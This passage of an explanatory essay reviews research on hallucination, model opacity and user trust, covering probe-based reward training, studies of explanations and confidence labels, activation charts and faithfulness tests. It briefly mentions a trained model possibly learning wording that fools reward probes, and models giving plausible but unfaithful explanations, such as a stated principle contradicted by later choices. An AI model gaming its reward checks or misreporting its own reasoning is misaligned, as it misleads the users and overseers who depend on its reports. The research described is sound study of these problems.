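In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to hallucinate less. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each suspect claim. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and training rewards the changes that score well. All the probes learned from the verdicts of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web to check claims. Once trained, the probes cost about a ninetieth as much to run as Gemini.

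During training, the reward probes read the activations of the original, frozen Gemma, not those of the model being trained. That model therefore can't raise its reward just by rearranging its own activations, but it could still learn wording that misleads the probes.

The finished system hallucinated 58 percent less than the original model, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which improved what followed, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. To get this result, the system used the best of 32 attempts at each correction. With the detector and inserted corrections but no new training, the original model hallucinated about 31 percent less. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the detectors whenever the model is in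 use.

The probes show that activations contain information about which claims are likely to be false. They don't explain how the model arrives at a false claim, and they don't make its weights easier to read.

### Blends in image generators

An image generator makes no statements, so hallucination needs another definition. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) defines it as an output with zero or negligible probability under the real distribution of the data. A mode is a region where the data are concentrated. In mode interpolation, the generator blends two plausible outputs *x* and *y* into θ*x* + (1 − θ)*y*, with θ between 0 and 1, and the result falls in the empty space between modes. The study trained a generator on single numbers from a few separate clusters and drew 100 million samples. Some fell between neighbouring clusters, where there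 were almost no real data.

The earlier example of two one-pixel training images, −1 and +1, suggests how this can happen. The exact denoiser for them is *D*(*x*) = tanh(*x*/σ²), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. The slope of *D* at *x* = 0 is 1/σ², which is 25 when σ is 0.2 and 10,000 when σ is 0.01. Suppose a network can't learn such a steep slope and stays at 25. In the last step, a pixel at 0.02 should become 1, but the network moves it to tanh(0.5), or 0.46, a shade of grey found in neither training image.

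An exact denoiser would avoid the blend but would only copy its training images. Text has a similar trade-off. A model that repeats random documents from an error-free training set makes no errors, but it produces nothing new. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to cover the full range of valid text.

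Nor does writing the denoiser as an explicit formula prevent errors, as the three-legged trousers from Kamb and Ganguli's patch formula show.

### Cause or obstacle

False citations are the best evidence that the form of the weights matters. Authors and publishers mention a publication's title in many places, so models' frequent invention of references can't be explained by titles that appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A database also returns nothing when it has no entry, while a base model assigns some probability to every possible next token. Claude's known-answer features are an imperfect substitute for checking whether an entry exists.

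But this argument is about how a system stores facts, which is separate from whether people can read it. An encrypted database is unreadable without the key, yet the program that uses it can still report that an entry is missing. The system with the rule for random birthdays is readable and still produces made-up dates. To avoid hallucination, a system has to detect that it lacks a fact and then decline to answer, and neither step requires a person to understand its weights.

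The claim that opacity makes hallucination harder to handle has better support, but more for some purposes than others. Developers can reduce the number of errors despite opacity, since the check for agreement between two answers needed no access to the weights. Opacity is a more serious obstacle to guaranteeing limits on errors. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that AI is absent from many financial and safety-critical uses because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour, and that better interpretability could help to limit the possible errors. The detectors do not yet provide such limits, because their accuracy varies with the subject and the kind of error.

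Opacity also makes individual errors difficult to correct. In a database, correcting a false birthday means changing one entry. Shone and Dunlap found that a language model retrieves each fact along several paths. An engineer would therefore probably have to change many neurons to correct the date, and then check that the model's answers to other questions had not changed.

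## Opacity and users' trust

Developers can't yet correct such errors reliably, so users have to decide which of a model's answers to accept, usually from the text alone. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude towards an agent under uncertainty, from reliance, a choice about what to do. Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

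Trust can change without any clear change in reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the claims in an AI's answers about research papers beside the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, by 0.44 standard deviations, but the study found no significant difference in how much they relied on it.

Less trust isn't necessarily better. If a model is right 80 percent of the time and a wary user rejects answers at random, about 80 percent of the rejected answers will be right.

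### Whether opacity makes people distrustful

*Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, asks readers to imagine a product that affects them even though they have never seen it, nobody is accountable for it, and no one really knows how it works. It argues that people would be unlikely to trust a food or health practice like that. But the example combines opacity with other good reasons for distrust, so it can't show how much opacity matters.

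Many people use these systems without trusting them much. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll reported by AI Directory (2026), 51 percent of Americans said they used AI for research, but only 21 percent said they trusted its information most or almost all of the time.

Trust also varies widely between people who use the same opaque models. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini had risen in nearly every market it tracked, with distrust concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent between late 2024 and August 2026, while among Republicans it rose from 45 to 56 percent. Overall confidence stayed at about 46 percent, although the share of people who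 said they understood the basics of AI rose from 50 to 59 percent.

The models were equally unreadable to both parties, so opacity can't explain why the party that had trusted them more came to trust them less than the other. Opacity could still lower everyone's trust by a similar amount, which comparisons between groups wouldn't reveal.

When people explain why they check AI answers or are cautious about them, they mostly mention mistakes and what is at stake. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. In the previous month, 81 percent had received at least one false answer. Their most common reasons for checking answers were to be sure of the facts for themselves (58.5 percent) and to be sure of them before passing them on (52.2 percent). The survey didn't list "not knowing how the model works" as a reason,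 so we can't tell how many people would have chosen it. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), participants said they were cautious because of earlier wrong answers and broken links.

Howdy's *Almost Everyone Has Tried AI. But Do Americans Trust AI?* surveyed people on what would raise their trust. 51 percent chose more transparency about how companies use data, and 35 percent chose better answers to simple questions. A company's own survey is weak evidence, but the transparency these respondents wanted was about their data, not the weights.

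### Explanations, links and wrong answers

Better explanations might at least help people rely on the right answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight difficult two-choice questions after seeing a response to each from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses included an explanation with supporting details, and some included three links to sources. The last column below averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

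| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more of the model's answers, both right and wrong. People's accuracy still rose slightly, because acceptance increased more for right answers. This gain is a poor reason to recommend explanations, since anything that makes people accept more answers from a mostly correct model will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them notice mistakes.

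Compared with a bare answer, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when links were included, with or without an explanation. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 10 percentage points with links alone, but by only about 1 point with links and an explanation. Even with links alone, people accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link got 37 percent of the questions right, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't. Some of that difference may exist because careful people open more links.

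Contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. For example, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent when it was consistent. However, only three explanations contained contradictions, and those questions may have differed in other ways.

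In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) divided 125 people into five groups of 25. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and participants were unlikely to be able to solve them. The percentages of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the published accuracy figures.

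| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, written reasoning greatly increased people's acceptance of right answers and barely changed their acceptance of wrong ones. The study's conclusion that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them therefore goes too far for written reasoning. People who saw the reasoning judged 60.4 percent of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments for and against. The two-sided arguments seem better at exposing errors, but the groups were so small that differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

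### What the model knows and what people think it knows

A model's probabilities often give better information about its errors than its explanations do. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 people in total, showing them answers and explanations from three now-outdated models and asking how likely each answer was to be right.

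The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78 (0.5 is chance), but people who read the standard explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging the answers. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is A", a difference small enough to be noise.

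Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's probability, so that "I am sure" went with a high probability and "I am not sure" with a low one. People's judgments of the model improved, but their own answers did not become more accurate, because people who doubted the model seldom knew enough to find a better answer. When participants overruled the model in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. A warning therefore helps most when the user can check the model's answer.

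### Confidence labels

Chatbots could show such warnings directly. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, about gardening, physics or a medicine, and asked them to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5. Some people also saw a sign of the chatbot's confidence, which the researchers had set to high or low regardless of whether the answer was right. Among these people, right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Answers marked as high-confidence also averaged 3.77, and those marked as low-confidence 3.62, so the confidence signal changed ratings as much as the answer's correctness did.

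People also disagree about what confidence scores mean. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was right. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its work, an interpretation that gives users little reason to check the answer themselves.

More detailed signals of uncertainty had side effects in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, in which 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with an AI's help. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent. A diagram showing the uncertainty of each step in the argument reduced the share of questions for which people opened links from 56 to 32 percent. No display significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62 and 66 percent in all four groups.

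Models' self-reported confidence is also an imperfect signal. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects how likely it is to stick with an answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that equivalent ways of asking for confidence can produce scores different enough to change a decision based on them.

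Looking inside the model doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations recorded just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. Some hallucination detectors do much better, but only on certain subjects.

### Showing users a model's activations

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 ordinary users to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Some participants then saw a chart of traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which the software calculated from the model's internal activations. The chart raised trust in the chatbot (*d* = 0.46), but there was no evidence that it helped people anticipate unintended behaviour, which is worrying for a safety feature.

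A larger study had a better outcome. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, used Llama 3.1 8B and six traits. For each trait, they subtracted the model's average activations when it showed the opposite trait from those when it showed the trait itself. This gave a direction *v*, and the reading for a message was

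score = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²

where *a* is the list of activations at the last token of the user's message and ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*. Of the 246 participants, about a third saw no chart, a third saw a fixed one, and a third saw one that changed during the conversation. Afterwards they rated how the chatbot had behaved. Ratings from people who had seen a chart were closer to the average scores (*d* = −0.36), and the changing chart worked better than the fixed one. People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, while people with one did not.

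The study counted the scores as the correct answers, which is a weakness. People who had seen some or all of the scores gave ratings closer to them, but this could happen even if the scores described the conversations badly. One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. Its average score was −0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the study recorded a large error. But if the replies were kind, the participant judged them correctly and the score measured something else. The scores did closely follow the level of each trait that the researchers had written into test instructions. Independent raters would also have to judge the conversations to establish whether the chart improves people's understanding.

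Neither study measured whether users relied appropriately on factual answers. The 2025 chart included a reading for hallucination, but that reading was only weakly related to the level of hallucination specified in the instructions.

### Why a model's explanation is not a reading of its weights

A chatbot generates an explanation of its answer as it does any other text, one token at a time. It uses its weights to compute each token, but they aren't part of its input, so it can't read them. Attention does give it access to some activations from earlier in the conversation. An explanation may therefore draw on how the model reached its answer, but nothing guarantees that it does. Claude, for example, mentioned a carry it hadn't used.

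Reasoning written before the answer has a closer connection to it, because the model reads its own text as it continues. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that even this text can be a valid derivation without being the calculation the model performed, and that it can omit factors that affected the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes the real process and plausible if it merely convinces people.

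Plausible explanations can mislead users because a model can produce them equally well for wrong answers. People tend to take detail, order and technical vocabulary as signs of competence. Kim and colleagues generated their explanations by asking a model why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. When responses had no links, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reviews similar findings and warns that such explanations can make users less able to detect errors.

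Still, self-explanations are not worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, treated them much like proposed laws of behaviour and tested whether they predict new cases. A model answered a question, for instance whether a patient had heart disease, and explained why. Other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The measure was

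gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raised accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, the gain would be 25 percent, because they would have removed a quarter of the errors. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations worked better than those from other models that gave the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

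However, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the new case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. A user who had accepted the stated principle as a law would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

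### An intelligible account or a tested record

If explanations and labels are unreliable, users may need some other justification for trusting a model. Some philosophers hold that people can justifiably trust an output only if someone can give an intelligible account of how the system produced it. Others, called computational reliabilists, hold that a good track record is enough.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) developed computational reliabilism for computer simulations, which are also too complicated for anyone to follow in full. It lists four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, robustness tests, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the idea to algorithms in general. Its working definition is that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it comes from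 a reliable algorithm, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and patients were reasonable to take it because it worked. Understanding how a system works can also give false comfort. *Beyond transparency* discusses an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. Someone who can follow its steps may feel justified in accepting the verdict, even though the algorithm is too unreliable to justify doing so.

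But "most of the time" is too low a standard for many uses. A system that gives the right dose of a drug 60 percent of the time would meet it. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarizes the debate and adds that acting on an output may require stronger evidence than believing it, and that a reliable system can still be unethical.

Unfamiliar cases are the hardest test for reliabilism. Suppose a medical chatbot is right on 95 percent of familiar questions and 60 percent of unfamiliar ones. If 2 percent of the questions on a test are unfamiliar, it will score 94.3 percent. That score is correct for the test's mix of questions, but in a clinic where 30 percent are unfamiliar, the chatbot's accuracy will be 84.5 percent, and a patient with an unfamiliar question will have only a 60 percent chance of a right answer.

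A reliabilist can answer that reliability was always meant to be conditional. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it for a particular task and traces the idea to processes that work "in the relevant circumstances". The chatbot's record therefore doesn't justify trusting it in the new clinic until someone tests it there. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help a user who can't tell whether a question is unfamiliar. The comparison with medicines is also weaker here, because a drug trial specifies the dose and the kind of patient, while people can ask a chatbot anything.

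An explicit law could predict a model's behavior in cases that nobody has tested. Claude's familiarity rule, for example, predicts trouble with little-known facts about famous people, even if a test covered only well-known facts. But researchers find laws by studying particular inputs, and these laws can fail on others, as the circuit account of "John gave a drink to …" did. A law of the network also predicts only what the system will output, not whether the output is true.

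A good record seems sufficient for familiar cases, and requiring an explanation that users can understand would rule out many useful tools. For unfamiliar cases, a law can show where to look for failures, but users need new tests to find out whether the law still holds. Reliabilists can accept this, since a law that has passed such tests is itself evidence of reliability, but they deny that trust always requires a law.

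### Who could use an explicit law

Auditors would probably benefit most. They check a system on other people's behalf and have time to study it, so even a long or technical law could be useful to them, provided it comes with an error rate and the range of inputs it covers. They could use it to choose test cases, concentrating on inputs where it predicts failure or its range ends. If the law were accurate enough, it could also support a guarantee like the ones Gross and colleagues proved for small transformers.

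Developers need a law that correctly predicts the effects of changes to the network. An engineer who wants to stop a model from inventing details about famous people has to know which parts to edit and what else those parts do. A law with thousands of clauses could still help, because software could search it.

An ordinary user could do little with a formula for thousands of neurons. Few people would even read one before accepting an answer, since most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link. A short warning based on the law would be more practical, such as "This chatbot often makes up little-known facts about famous people." It would tell users when to be careful without explaining the mechanism. Researchers would also have to test the warning on users, because the labels in Warren and colleagues' experiment influenced people just as much when they were wrong.
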